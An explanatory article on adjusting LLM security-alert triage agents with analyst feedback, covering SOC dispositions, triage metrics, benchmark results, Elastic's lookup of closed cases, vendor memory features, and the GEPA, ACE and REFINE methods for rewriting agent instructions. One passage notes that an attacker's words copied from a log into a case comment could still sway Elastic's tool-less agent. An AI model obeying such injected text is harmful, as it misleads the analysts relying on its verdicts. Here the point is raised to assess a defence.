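# Training AI security agents from analyst feedback: refinement, trial periods and flawed labels

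## How security alerts are triaged and what analysts record

AI security agents are programs, built on large language models (LLMs), that investigate security alerts and judge whether each one points to an attack. They work alongside a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems and handles its alerts. A newly installed agent has no information about which logins, scripts and suppliers are normal at a company, so security teams adjust it using human analysts' decisions and corrections. A team can show the agent past decisions as it works, use them to rewrite its instructions, or retrain the underlying model on them. All three methods depend on what analysts record, and analysts make most of their records for other purposes.

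### From detection rule to closure

A security information and event management system (SIEM) stores logs, makes them searchable and raises an alert when they match a detection rule, which is a written condition. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case. A user logged in to a mail server from an address inside the network. This triggered a rule in Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, that matches successful logins to that server. The alert had a severity of 3 out of 15. Nearby logs showed seven successful logins to the same account within three minutes, which could have come from a script using a stolen password or from a mail program reconnecting.

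In a staffed SOC, this alert would go to a tier-1 analyst, usually one of the more junior people on the team. The analyst would triage it, deciding whether to escalate it for further action or dismiss it. Here the analyst would look for failed logins, connections from outside the network and other suspicious activity on the account. The logs held none of these, so the analyst could dismiss the alert. A string of failed attempts from an unknown address would have been a reason to escalate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which tier 1 does the initial triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensics and hunts for threats. The least experienced analysts therefore make the decision that is hardest to undo, because a dismissed alert, unlike an escalated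 one, may never be reviewed again.

On closing, the analyst records a disposition: the decision, with any written reason. In Microsoft Sentinel, a widely used SIEM, this step is mandatory, and Microsoft offers five choices:

- True positive, for an alert that pointed to a real threat.
- Benign positive, for activity that looked suspicious but that the organisation expected.
- False positive caused by a mistake in the rule's logic.
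- False positive caused by wrong data.
- Undetermined, for a case that the analyst could not settle.

A benign positive occurs when a rule fires correctly on legitimate activity. Microsoft's examples are a penetration test (an attack the organisation commissions against itself) and an administrator who raises their own access rights to deploy an approved change. The mail login is also a benign positive, although Tsegai and colleagues, whose agents had only two labels, classed it as a false positive. This looser usage is common. SOC practitioners questioned by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic attributed most of the false positives in their queues to "benign triggers", another name for benign positives. The difference matters when teaching an agent. Faulty alert logic is fixed by repairing the rule, but recognising a benign positive depends on a fact about the organisation, which an agent can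 apply to later alerts only if somebody supplies it.

### Metrics, base rates and the cost of a mistake

The words "true positive" and "false positive" also have a second use, in grading the person or agent who does the triage. Here the positive class is a real attack, and the verdict under test is the decision to escalate. A true positive (TP) is an attack that the agent escalates, and a false positive (FP) is a harmless alert that it escalates. A false negative (FN) is an attack that it dismisses, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless alert that it dismisses. The mail login was therefore a benign positive for the rule and, once dismissed, a true negative for the agent. The usual measures follow from the four counts:

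- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real attacks that the agent escalates. The miss rate is one minus recall.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all verdicts that are right.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a single score that is high only when precision and recall are both high.

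All four require knowing which alerts were attacks. In daily work, the only available answer is usually the analyst's disposition, and analysts make mistakes. Ndichu and colleagues therefore use separate symbols for an alert's true class and the label an analyst assigns to it. Comparing results with dispositions gives an agreement rate, which equals accuracy only where the dispositions are correct.

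Accuracy is a poor measure of triage because successful attacks are so rare. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Only 0.01% were connected to a successful attack, so a program that dismissed every alert would be 99.99% accurate and miss every successful attack. Benign triggers made up 49% of alerts, and at least 27% came from failed attacks. These figures cover only network alerts at one research institution with an unusually open network, so other SOCs will have different base rates.

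A low base rate also lowers precision, a point Ndichu and colleagues credit to Axelsson's earlier work on the base-rate fallacy. If 100 of a million alerts are attacks, an agent that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly escalates 1% of harmless alerts will escalate 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless alerts, so its precision is just under 1%.

The two kinds of mistake have different consequences. A needless escalation wastes an analyst's time. Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases* puts the manual work of a first analysis at 15 to 20 minutes, and TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* reports a company figure of 30 minutes. Both figures come from a vendor that sells products meant to save this time. A missed attack gives the intruder more time. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described a federal agency whose security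 software detected an intruder's tool on a server on 15 July 2024. Nobody noticed the alert, and the agency discovered the intrusion only on 31 July. By then, the intruders had scanned the network and broken into a second server. Staff overlooked this alert rather than wrongly dismissing it, but a wrong dismissal leaves an intruder just as free. Investigations after an attack are also slow, and at the supercomputing centre they took 53 days on average.

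An agent should not necessarily escalate whenever it is in doubt, because needless escalations can add many hours of work for analysts. The centre's SOC had nine members and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If an agent there needlessly escalated 1% of the alerts on the quietest day, and each took an analyst 15 minutes, the team would have 60 extra hours of work.

### What an LLM agent does with an alert

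An LLM agent takes over much of the tier-1 analyst's routine. It reads the alert, queries logs and other sources, and returns a verdict with reasons. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how one commercial product does this. By default the agent starts five minutes after the alert, so that late events can arrive. It first reads the alert's own details and stops there if they point clearly to harmless activity. Otherwise it checks file hashes, domains and internet addresses against threat intelligence, looks up when each first appeared on the network, and reconstructs which process started which. It then plans further searches based on what it has found. It returns a true-positive or false-positive verdict, a confidence level and a written explanation, on average within 60 seconds.

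Products differ in what happens after the agent reaches a verdict. Splunk's agent recommends a disposition but changes no fields itself. According to Microsoft, its Security Alert Triage Agent resolves an alert that it judges to be a false alarm and leaves the incident open for an analyst if it finds a threat. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* shows administrators how to build a system that closes only high-confidence false positives and sends less certain ones to a person. When an agent closes an alert that no human has looked at (auto-closure), its miss rate is the first tier's miss rate for those alerts.

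### How well agents triage before any local feedback

The most detailed measurement of that miss rate comes from ALERT-BENCH, a test that Tsegai and colleagues published in October 2026. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through Wazuh and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which belonged to a staged attack. Each agent received one alert at a time and had to find any further evidence itself with a set of search tools. The correct answers came from the attack annotations in the recorded data, so analysts' mistakes could not distort the scores.

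Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. With Direct-Prompt, the agent runs up to three searches and answers in one pass. With ReAct, it uses each search result to guide the next search. Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote. With Self-Refine, the agent criticises and revises its own answer, and with Chain-of-Verification, it writes questions to check its answer before revising it. The researchers ran each approach once on every alert, for a total of 6,235 investigations.

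All five missed a large share of the attacks. The simplest, Direct-Prompt, did best, with an F1 of 0.744 and a recall of 0.596, so it dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The other four had F1 scores between 0.371 and 0.625. The worst, Chain-of-Verification, missed 70.2% of the attacks and used more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt. Direct-Prompt's scores imply a precision of about 0.99 and an accuracy of about 93%, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that it missed so many attacks.

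The transcripts point to three weaknesses. The largest is how the agents handled empty searches. When ReAct's searches returned no records, it dismissed 98.6% of the attack alerts; when at least one search returned something, it dismissed 30.3%. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing, but the agents tended to treat it as a sign that the alert was harmless. Across the five approaches, investigations that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks, so the habit can look sound in aggregate. Some attacks may leave few traces, which would explain part of the link between empty searches and missed attacks. But on the 120 attack alerts where Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records, they escalated similar numbers, 85 and 79, so much of the gap between them seems to come from their searches.

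Self-review made the agents' verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but reversed 79 right ones, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but reversed 132. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the agent had found no new records and had only reinterpreted the same evidence. The agents also took no extra care before dismissing an alert, which is riskier than escalating it. They made about as many searches before a dismissal as before an escalation, and in four of the five approaches, fewer of the searches before a dismissal returned anything.

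Even GPT-4.1 can do better than this. Tsegai and colleagues later built AIDA, a system in which one LLM role gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides, requiring stronger evidence for dismissal. On the same alerts, AIDA missed 3.1% of attacks and reached an F1 of 0.958, while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The debate between roles may explain less of the gain than expected from the design. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first role alone reached an F1 of 0.917, against 0.952 for the full system, and the difference was within the margin of error. That role's instructions include the advice that an empty search proves nothing and that, for scanning, the alert itself is often the only evidence. This advice suited the test well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning. AIDA also performed well on a second scenario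 with more varied attacks, with an F1 of 0.927 on 337 alerts.

Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to a working SOC today. First, attacks made up 18% of the sample, against 0.01% at the supercomputing centre. AIDA wrongly escalated about 1.2% of harmless alerts, and at the centre's base rate its precision would fall from 94.8% to below 1%. Second, the GPT-4.1 version tested dates from April 2025, eighteen months before the paper. The five plain approaches ran on no other model, so their scores are better evidence of how such agents fail than of how often current agents fail.

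Records from real SOCs show a similar pattern, though their labels are less certain. For *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) collected several thousand investigations from production environments, each with a recorded final decision. A single agent with search tools scored an F1 of 0.66 on alerts that needed action. It averaged 0.54 when sorting the remaining alerts into benign positives, the two kinds of false positive and undetermined cases. Their multi-agent system raised the scores to 0.78 and 0.69. Sorting harmless alerts by cause was harder for every system they tested, and local knowledge ought to help with it.

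### The feedback that analysts leave

Analysts supply that knowledge in two ways. They give some feedback on purpose, knowing that it may change the agent. Developers infer the rest from the work analysts ordinarily do to handle alerts.

Required closure reasons are a plentiful source of inferred feedback, because no incident can be closed without one. Microsoft made the field mandatory to help SOCs measure alert quality and tune out false positives, which has more to do with maintaining rules than with teaching agents. A closure reason gives the agent the alert's class but not the evidence for it, unless the analyst explains that in the comment field. It also doesn't show whether "expected" means always or only during this week's penetration test. Some labels don't reflect a judgement on the individual alert at all. According to Microsoft, when an analyst classifies an incident in Microsoft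 Defender, every alert in it gets the same classification. *Investigation Alert and Incident Selections*, from the security monitoring company Expel, includes a closure reason for alerts that the system closed automatically because an investigation had reached its maximum number of alerts. A model trained to read that reason as "harmless" would be treating a system limit as an analyst's judgement.

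A reversed verdict is more informative because it shows which alert the analyst thinks the agent got wrong, and in which direction, though it does not identify the faulty step. An unreversed verdict is harder to interpret because the analyst may have agreed with it or may never have looked at it. Reversals also come mostly from alerts that reach a person, so an attack that the agent closed by itself will seldom produce one. Even when an analyst accepts a verdict, the agent may have influenced the decision. Splunk suggests that analysts use its agent's recommendation to skip repetitive steps and close some findings quickly, and a disposition reached that way partly repeats the agent's own verdict.

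An analyst's actions are the most informative of the inferred signals. The records that Wei and colleagues collected include the analyst's steps, the queries and their results, and the final decision, which together show an agent where a competent analyst looks and when to stop. In Sentinel, an analyst can also change an incident's severity, run a playbook (a prepared sequence of response steps) or create a rule to handle similar incidents automatically. A log of these actions omits the analyst's reasons. An analyst may create such a rule because the activity is harmless or, in Microsoft's example, because a penetration test is under way and the requirements have changed for a few days.

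Analysts give a thumbs up or thumbs down deliberately, with one click, but the rating's usefulness depends on what it refers to. Google Cloud's *Monitor alerts on the Triage Agent dashboard* describes separate counts of ratings for the verdict, the investigation steps, the summary and the suggested next steps, so a SOC can tell a wrong conclusion from a badly written one. With only two possible verdicts, a thumbs down on the verdict also implies the right answer, but a thumbs down on a search step doesn't indicate which search would have been better. Splunk asks for a brief written reason with each rating, which supplies some of that missing information.

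Written corrections are the only form of feedback in which the analyst states a general rule. Microsoft's agent accepts them for reported emails, once per alert. The analyst changes the classification, explains why in plain language and previews the "lesson" that the agent derives from the explanation. The software checks the lesson for relevance and for conflicts with earlier feedback. Microsoft's guidance shows that wording matters. The agent can test emails against a correction that names the one domain from which file-sharing emails may come, but not against one that mentions only "authorized providers". Even a well-worded correction is one person's generalisation from one email, so it may miss exceptions, and it can become outdated if a supplier changes its domain.

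Vendors differ in how firmly they separate the two kinds. When an analyst reverses a verdict in Microsoft's agent, the reversal and the written reason go into an audit record and change nothing until the analyst explicitly chooses to teach the agent with them. Stellar Cyber's *Alert Auto Triage* describes a looser arrangement, in which analysts confirm or override verdicts and this feedback improves later results through "continuous learning". This arrangement can draw on far more decisions than Microsoft's, but they include some that analysts made in a hurry to clear the queue and didn't intend as lessons.

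## Giving the agent past analyst decisions as context

The simplest way to use analysts' decisions leaves the model unchanged. The software stores earlier dispositions and corrections, looks up the relevant ones when a new alert arrives, and adds them to the agent's context, the text the LLM receives before it answers. A new decision can affect the next alert within minutes, and a team can withdraw that decision by deleting its record.

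*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin et al., 2025) describes the general procedure. The software stores pairs, each consisting of a past task and the agent's handling of it. For a new task, it selects a set number of pairs whose tasks are most similar, and the model reads them as worked examples. In triage, the task is an alert, and the handling is an investigation with its disposition. Developers can measure similarity by converting each record into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. They can also require an exact match on one field, such as the detection rule that fired.

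### Elastic's lookup of closed cases

Elastic, which sells a SIEM and uses it in its own SOC, has published a detailed account of using this method. At first its agents had only the current alert and the logs they could search, and their verdicts matched the analysts' about 60% of the time. The agents also wrote long summaries in each case, but analysts stopped reading them because reading a wrong paragraph took longer than triaging the alert by hand.

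Elastic then built a parent workflow that runs 12 smaller ones. Many of these are fixed queries, which the company found faster and cheaper than letting an agent search. One query takes the identifier of the rule that fired and fetches the past 30 days of alerts from that rule that belong to closed cases. Each case has some fields that analysts fill in and some that the agents fill in, and the prompt for the first agent explains how to read them:

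| Case field | Who fills it in | How the agent should read it |
|---|---|---|
| Closure reason | Analyst (required) | As the truth |
| Summary of why the case was closed | Analyst | As the truth |
| "AI Incorrect?" switch | Analyst (optional) | As a sign that the AI was wrong in this case |
| AI verdict and confidence | Agent | As evidence of how often the AI is right on such cases |
| Comments | Analysts and agents | As material for finding patterns |

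That first agent, the Pattern Finder, compares the new alert with the closed cases. It also receives the rule's investigation guide, a set of triage steps that the company's detection engineers write, and details about the user. Its output includes the percentage of the last 50 cases that were false positives or benign, a label of "rare" or "common", a recommended severity and notes on any patterns. When it finds an earlier case with exactly the same type of activity, it must link to that case so an analyst can check it.

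The Pattern Finder has no search tools. Elastic says this makes it faster and prevents injected content from overriding its behaviour. The second claim seems too strong. Without tools, the agent cannot run a query that an attacker planted in a log, but the attacker's words could still influence its analysis if somebody copied them into a case comment.

The second agent investigates the alert, following the investigation guide if there is one and a generic procedure otherwise. It runs its own queries and returns a verdict with a confidence level. Its report must also explain whether the alert matches or contradicts the Pattern Finder's analysis. A third agent summarizes the results in a comment for the case and the team's Slack channel. The workflow runs again whenever another alert is added to the case, until an analyst takes over the case.

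Suppose the agents label an alert suspicious, and an analyst closes it as a false positive, noting that the program belongs to the IT department. The next time the rule fires, the Pattern Finder receives the old verdict, the closure reason and the note. Elastic shows one real case in which the agent identified from past closures that the AI had been overclassifying alerts from a rule. The agent also found requests that analysts had already filed to tune that rule.

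### What the rise from 60% to 92% measures

After these changes, the share of AI verdicts that Elastic counts as correct rose from 60% to 92%, with no change of model. Elastic compares each AI verdict with the analyst's reason for closing the alert, so the figure measures agreement with analysts. It covers all alerts together, and Elastic gives no separate figure for recall. When most alerts are harmless, agreement can rise by 32 points just because the agents raise fewer false alarms, even if they miss as many attacks as before.

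Access to past closures makes this problem worse, because it shows the agent which answer is usual. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. A program that dismissed every alert from that rule would agree with the analysts at least 96% of the time and might miss both alerts that mattered. It would therefore be useful to compare the agent with a program that always repeats the most common closure reason for each rule. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the 92% comes from investigation rather than copying.

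It is also unclear how much the feedback helped, because Elastic added several kinds of context at once. The agents received past closures, investigation guides, and staff records that flag people who joined in the last 90 days or will leave in the next 90, as well as departments with elevated risk. The guides could account for much of the improvement, since the investigating agent follows them before any other instructions. Removing one kind of context at a time would have separated the effects, but Elastic published only a before-and-after comparison.

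Analysts' behaviour also changed between the two measurements. When agreement was 60%, they were ignoring the AI summaries, so their closure reasons were largely their own. When it was 92%, they were checking the summary and closing the case straight away. They could therefore see the verdict before choosing a reason, and people tend to lean towards an answer they have already seen. Even a moderate lean would raise measured agreement. For example, if the agents matched analysts' independent judgement on 84% of alerts, and analysts went along with half of the verdicts they would otherwise have overruled, measured agreement would be 92%. These inputs are invented, but they are consistent with the published figure.

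After the other changes, Elastic added a Slack button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct". One click assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes, tags the case and closes it. Given its timing, the button probably doesn't explain the original rise, but it affects any later measurement because agreeing is now easier than disagreeing, which still requires choosing a reason and, ideally, explaining it. The closed case then joins the 30-day history, where the Pattern Finder may treat the automatically generated notes as the analyst's own account.

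Disagreements are not always the agent's mistakes, either. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI companion in a SOC, describes seven tickets that the agent labeled malicious in its draft and the analyst closed as benign. Only one was a clear error by the agent. A Windows computer had contacted a harmless service that reports visitors' IP addresses, which triggered a rule because password-stealing malware uses such services too. The ticket linked to a report on one such program as background, and the agent mistook the report for evidence about the computer. Analysts had closed other tickets as benign because the network had already blocked the traffic. Elastic's method would count all seven as AI errors. It would also store blocked traffic as benign, which could mislead the agent if similar traffic later gets through.

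### Lessons and instructions written by analysts

Microsoft's triage agent uses lessons that analysts have saved, rather than retrieving whole cases. When a similar alert arrives, it uses the lesson as supporting evidence for its verdict. The agent also has preview support for some cloud and identity alerts, but analysts cannot yet teach it about those.

A feedback page lists every correction with the analyst's name, the original explanation, the derived lesson and a status (in use, not in use or in conflict with earlier feedback). Microsoft doesn't require a second person to approve lessons. Anyone with at least the agent's permissions can teach the agent, but only a Security Administrator can reject lessons afterwards, and must do so one at a time.

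A feedback button in a similar product may work differently. Microsoft's notice *Data security alert triage agent generally available* describes its separate agent for insider-risk alerts. Users can report alerts that the agent has miscategorized, but the reports go to Microsoft and do not enter the agent's memory, so the customer's agent doesn't learn from them directly.

Analysts can also correct an agent in the middle of an investigation. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou tested this in a university SOC whose tier-1 analysts are students, and described the work in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, a February 2026 workshop paper. Researchers worked there as entry-level analysts and built an agent that could search logs, look up internet addresses and identify a device's owner. The agent used gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, so the SOC could run it locally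 and keep its data inside the network.

On one real ticket, a rule had flagged web traffic as a possible SQL injection, an attack in which someone slips database commands into a request. The agent called the traffic an attack and recommended isolating the server, based on the rule's description and reports that the sender's address was malicious. The researcher acting as analyst told the agent to examine the actual traffic. The agent then found an ordinary request for an image and changed its verdict to a likely false positive. The image's filename contained "Reverse(1)", which the rule had misidentified as a database function.

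The correction was a one-sentence reminder to look at the evidence and supplied no local facts. The system prompt that Banstola and colleagues published already includes instructions to inspect web traffic and avoid relying too heavily on reputation reports. Either the researchers added those instructions after such mistakes, or the agent had them and did not follow them. The correction applied only to that ticket, and the researchers plan to reuse corrections from past tickets in future work. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can act on an instruction, but does not show whether it can remember the instruction for later tickets.

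The paper's quantitative results are also weaker than they first appear. Banstola and colleagues triaged eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and report an average time saving of about 40%. Their times for each ticket add up to 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, a saving of 36%. Almost all of it came from the four tickets they did by hand first, where the agent cut the time by 56%. On the four they did with the agent first, it saved only 4%. Familiarity with a ticket clearly made the second attempt faster, although one ticket in the second group also needed a long manual decoding step. The testers had also built the tool, which they acknowledge as a source of bias.

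### Reviewers' notes in code scanning

Code scanners, which search source code for possible vulnerabilities, also produce repeated false positives. When a reviewer marks a finding as safe to ignore and explains why in a comment, the scanner made by the company Semgrep tries to turn the comment into a "memory", a general instruction for later findings. An administrator's memory can take effect immediately, but an administrator must activate anyone else's, a safeguard that Microsoft's agent lacks. Each memory applies only to chosen projects and to one rule or class of vulnerability, unless the user selects all of them.

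Semgrep's *Inside the AI Memories Security Teams Are Writing* (2026) analysed thousands of these memories. About a quarter (25.6%) explained that certain code never runs in production, and another 21.9% described protections elsewhere in the software that the scanner could not detect. One team wrote, for example, that every route in its application passes through a component that checks the user's login. Both kinds of memory record facts about the organisation's systems that a general model lacks. Semgrep did not measure how often the memories led to correct dismissals.

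Datadog, another software company, requires its agent to compare past decisions with the current code. According to Maring, in *Reduce SAST false positives with agentic evaluation and Bits Memories*, the agent reads earlier false-positive reports for the same rule and the team's written notes, but relies on current evidence if the new finding differs. The reports apply across all of an organisation's repositories, so a dismissal in one can influence verdicts in another. Because the reports record only false positives, this history can push the agent only towards dismissing findings, unless the team's notes include warnings.

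At GitHub's Security Lab, the agent first investigates a finding and writes a report with references to the code. In a separate step, an LLM collects the reasons reviewers gave for dismissing earlier alerts in the same repository and checks whether any apply. In one case, a reviewer had recorded a custom permission check that the agent's first investigation had missed, and the LLM used that note to dismiss the alert. Because the investigation comes first, precedents cannot influence which evidence the agent gathers, whereas Elastic's investigating agent begins with the Pattern Finder's summary of past cases. GitHub's team credits its whole process with finding about 30 real vulnerabilities but did not measure the effect of the dismissal reasons separately.

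### How retrieval fails

A retrieved case can closely resemble the new alert but differ in the detail that determines whether the activity is malicious. For example, an intruder with a stolen password would trigger the same rule as the harmless mail-server login described earlier, and a lookup by rule would return the same list of benign closures.

Such a history is useful as a starting estimate. If two of the rule's last 50 alerts were attacks, the odds that a new one is an attack start at 2 to 48, a probability of 4%. If the agent then finds evidence that is ten times as common in attacks as in harmless logins, such as an unfamiliar foreign address, the odds become 20 to 48. That is a probability of 29%, far too high to dismiss the alert, but an agent that follows the majority of past cases would dismiss it anyway.

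Experiments suggest that agents rely heavily on similar past cases. Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, one each for medical records, driving and network intrusion detection. The more a new task resembled the retrieved past tasks, the more the agent's output resembled the earlier outputs, whether or not those were correct. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, but the pattern also appeared with the larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

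The intrusion-detection agent had to name the type of attack in 1,200 samples of network traffic, reading three past records each time. With a fixed store of 100 records, it was right 60.25% of the time. When Xiong and colleagues let it store every verdict it gave, accuracy was no better, at 60.00%. Storing only correct verdicts raised accuracy to 63.33%. Accuracy rose to 67.67% when the researchers also deleted unhelpful records. Once the agent had retrieved a record more than a set number of times, they removed it if the average quality of the answers it had informed was too low.

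Those gains depended on a perfect reviewer, which Xiong and colleagues simulated by using the correct answers. When an LLM judged the verdicts instead, deletion lowered accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%, because an unreliable judge can delete good records. Human analysts are presumably less reliable than the perfect reviewer but more reliable than the LLM. A SOC that deletes precedents based on analysts' dispositions could therefore make its agent worse if those dispositions are poor.

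Precedents can also conflict when two analysts close the same activity differently. Elastic's prompt treats both closures as true, and the published part of the prompt has no rule for choosing between them, so the outcome may depend on which cases the agent emphasises. Microsoft's conflict check compares a new lesson with earlier feedback, not with the facts, so a wrong old lesson can block a correct new one until somebody rewrites the new lesson or an administrator rejects the old one.

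Another weakness of written lessons is that the person or program writing them has to guess which details of the original case matter. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared agents that stored full records of past tasks with agents that stored only rules and summaries drawn from them, using three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks. Full records gave the higher success rate in seven of the nine combinations of model and task type, and the difference in the other two was within about one percentage point. A design that kept full records, wrote fresh guidance for a task when past results favoured doing so, and then discarded it beat the other three memory designs in eight of the nine combinations. None of the tasks involved security, and all had a clear measure of success, which triage often lacks.

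Elastic's system has part of this design, since the Pattern Finder uses the closed cases to write a new analysis for each alert. But the agents' summaries remain in the case comments, which the Pattern Finder later reads. Wang and colleagues warn that deleting a faulty rule does not correct records it has already influenced, and a faulty AI summary could persist in the same way.

Temporary exceptions are particularly dangerous as precedents. During a penetration test, analysts may close dozens of alerts as expected activity. With a 30-day lookup, those closures remain among the precedents for up to a month. If an intruder uses the same technique a week after the test, the agent will find a history of harmless cases. A short window limits the damage, but it also excludes past decisions about harmless jobs that run once a quarter. By contrast, a lesson in Microsoft's agent stays in use until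 an administrator rejects it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes a similar problem in older security tools, where suppressions of false positives accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules.

Vendors' advice on how broad a lesson should be seems to conflict. Semgrep's *best practices for memories* discourages notes that apply only to the original finding, while Microsoft warns against universal statements such as "Mass internal emails with attachments are phishing". Both companies' better examples contain a condition that the agent can check. One of Semgrep's covers requests to a named internal domain, and only when the path is hardcoded. Another of Semgrep's examples is much riskier because it declares a whole repository to be for testing and all findings in it safe to ignore. That memory becomes wrong as soon as someone puts the code into production, and the agent couldn't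 tell from the memory's wording that this had happened.

*MindMemOS* (2026) describes a general memory system for agents that keeps corrections relevant only to the current task out of long-term storage. Alert software could limit temporary exceptions in a similar way, but it would need more than the reason an alert was closed. For example, an analyst who closes an alert caused by a penetration test usually knows when the test will end. A field for that date would let the software stop retrieving the closure once the test is over.

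## Rewriting the agent's instructions from analyst decisions

A team can also use analysts' decisions to rewrite the agent's standing instructions, which apply to every alert of a given type, whereas a retrieved case affects only the alerts that resemble it. These instructions can be written as a skill, a document of rules, reasoning steps and conditions for using tools. Rewriting them doesn't change the model's weights, and staff can read a new skill before it goes live or return to the old one.

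To revise the agent's skill, the software first runs the agent on a batch of past alerts and compares its verdicts with the analysts' dispositions. It then gives an LLM the current skill, the agent's reasoning on each alert and a list of which verdicts differed, and prompts it to identify what is missing and rewrite the skill. Researchers call this step reflection. Suppose an agent escalates every login from an unfamiliar device, but analysts dismissed several that came from replacement laptops. The revised skill might instruct the agent to check the equipment register before escalating. The software reruns the agent with the revised skill and keeps the revision only if the results improve.

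Testing each revision matters because LLMs write poor skills unaided. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that on a general benchmark called SkillsBench, skills curated by people raised agents' pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3. On the same benchmark, *Skill∞* (2026) found that agents passed 45.5% of tasks with no skill, 42.9% with self-written skills and 60.7% with skills optimised by the paper's own method. SkillsBench checks results automatically, which a SOC can rarely do. More revision is not always better. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites a four-round experiment in which accuracy rose and then fell.

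### GEPA and ACE

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that keeps a pool of candidate prompts. In each round, it picks one, runs it on a few examples, and has an LLM revise it using the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as human graders' explanations. If the revision does better on those examples, GEPA tests it on a separate selection set and adds it to the pool. A search that always revises the best prompt so far tends to stop improving, so GEPA also keeps prompts that score highest on only some of the selection examples. It picks among them at random, favouring those that lead on more examples. Across four tasks with a small model, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score, so if the score is accuracy, a missed attack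 counts the same as a false alarm.

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, a method that builds a "playbook" of short, separate items instead of rewriting one text. One LLM role attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the outcome, and a third turns the lessons into new items. Ordinary software merges the items, counts how often each one helped or misled the agent, and removes near-duplicates. ACE avoids full rewrites because they can destroy useful detail. In one test of another method, an LLM condensed 18,282 tokens (pieces of words) of accumulated advice into 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved with no advice.

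Both methods need good feedback. On a test of labelling financial documents, ACE raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% when it had the correct answers, but only to 71.1% without them. More detailed feedback also helps. *EvoSkill v2* (2026) compared methods for revising skills on two benchmarks. Its own method beat a rival, SkillOpt, on both when given detailed correct answers, but when given only "pass" or "fail", it beat SkillOpt on one and tied on the other. A disposition without reasons is closer to "pass" or "fail", so a SOC that records analysts' reasons gives the reflecting LLM more information.

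### How REFINE protects recall

Chen, Long and Wang (2026), in *REFINE*, adapted these ideas to alert triage. Chen and Long work at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, and Wang at East China Normal University. They state the goal as a constrained optimisation, where S is a skill:

maximise Accuracy(S), subject to Recall(S) = 1.0

The constraint rules out any skill that misses even one threat in the past alerts used for learning, however many false alarms it would close. An agent that escalates everything satisfies the constraint but saves no work. Once the agent escalates every threat, its accuracy can rise only if it closes more harmless alerts, so maximising accuracy means maximising correct closures.

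GEPA and ACE start from an empty or human-written prompt. In REFINE, an LLM first reads the whole learning set in a single pass, identifies the features that separate escalated from dismissed alerts, and drafts an initial skill. The instructions for this step forbid fixed lists of trusted vendors and domains. They also require evidence that rules out the risk before the agent may suggest a dismissal, which addresses the careless dismissals that Tsegai and colleagues observed in untrained agents.

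REFINE then repeats the following steps:

1. It picks a parent skill from a pool, favouring skills with higher scores. No skill can be a parent more than twice.
2. It draws five alerts from the learning set, giving first priority to threats that the parent skill missed, then to false alarms, then to alerts it judged correctly. Default GEPA, by contrast, shuffles its examples without regard to the prompt's weaknesses, as *AdaGEPA* (2026) points out.
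3. An LLM revises the skill up to three times, each time building on the previous revision. A revision counts only if recall on the five alerts does not fall and either recall or accuracy rises. Otherwise the batch ends.
4. A batch recall gate keeps the most accurate revision that has a recall of 1.0 on the five alerts. If there is none, REFINE moves on without spending more of its budget on that batch.
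5. REFINE tests the surviving skill on the whole learning set and updates the pool.

The search stops after 1,000 runs of the agent on single alerts, or earlier if a skill gets every alert in the learning set right. A global recall gate then selects the most accurate skill with a recall of 1.0 on the whole set. If no skill qualifies, REFINE deploys nothing and people continue to triage those alerts.

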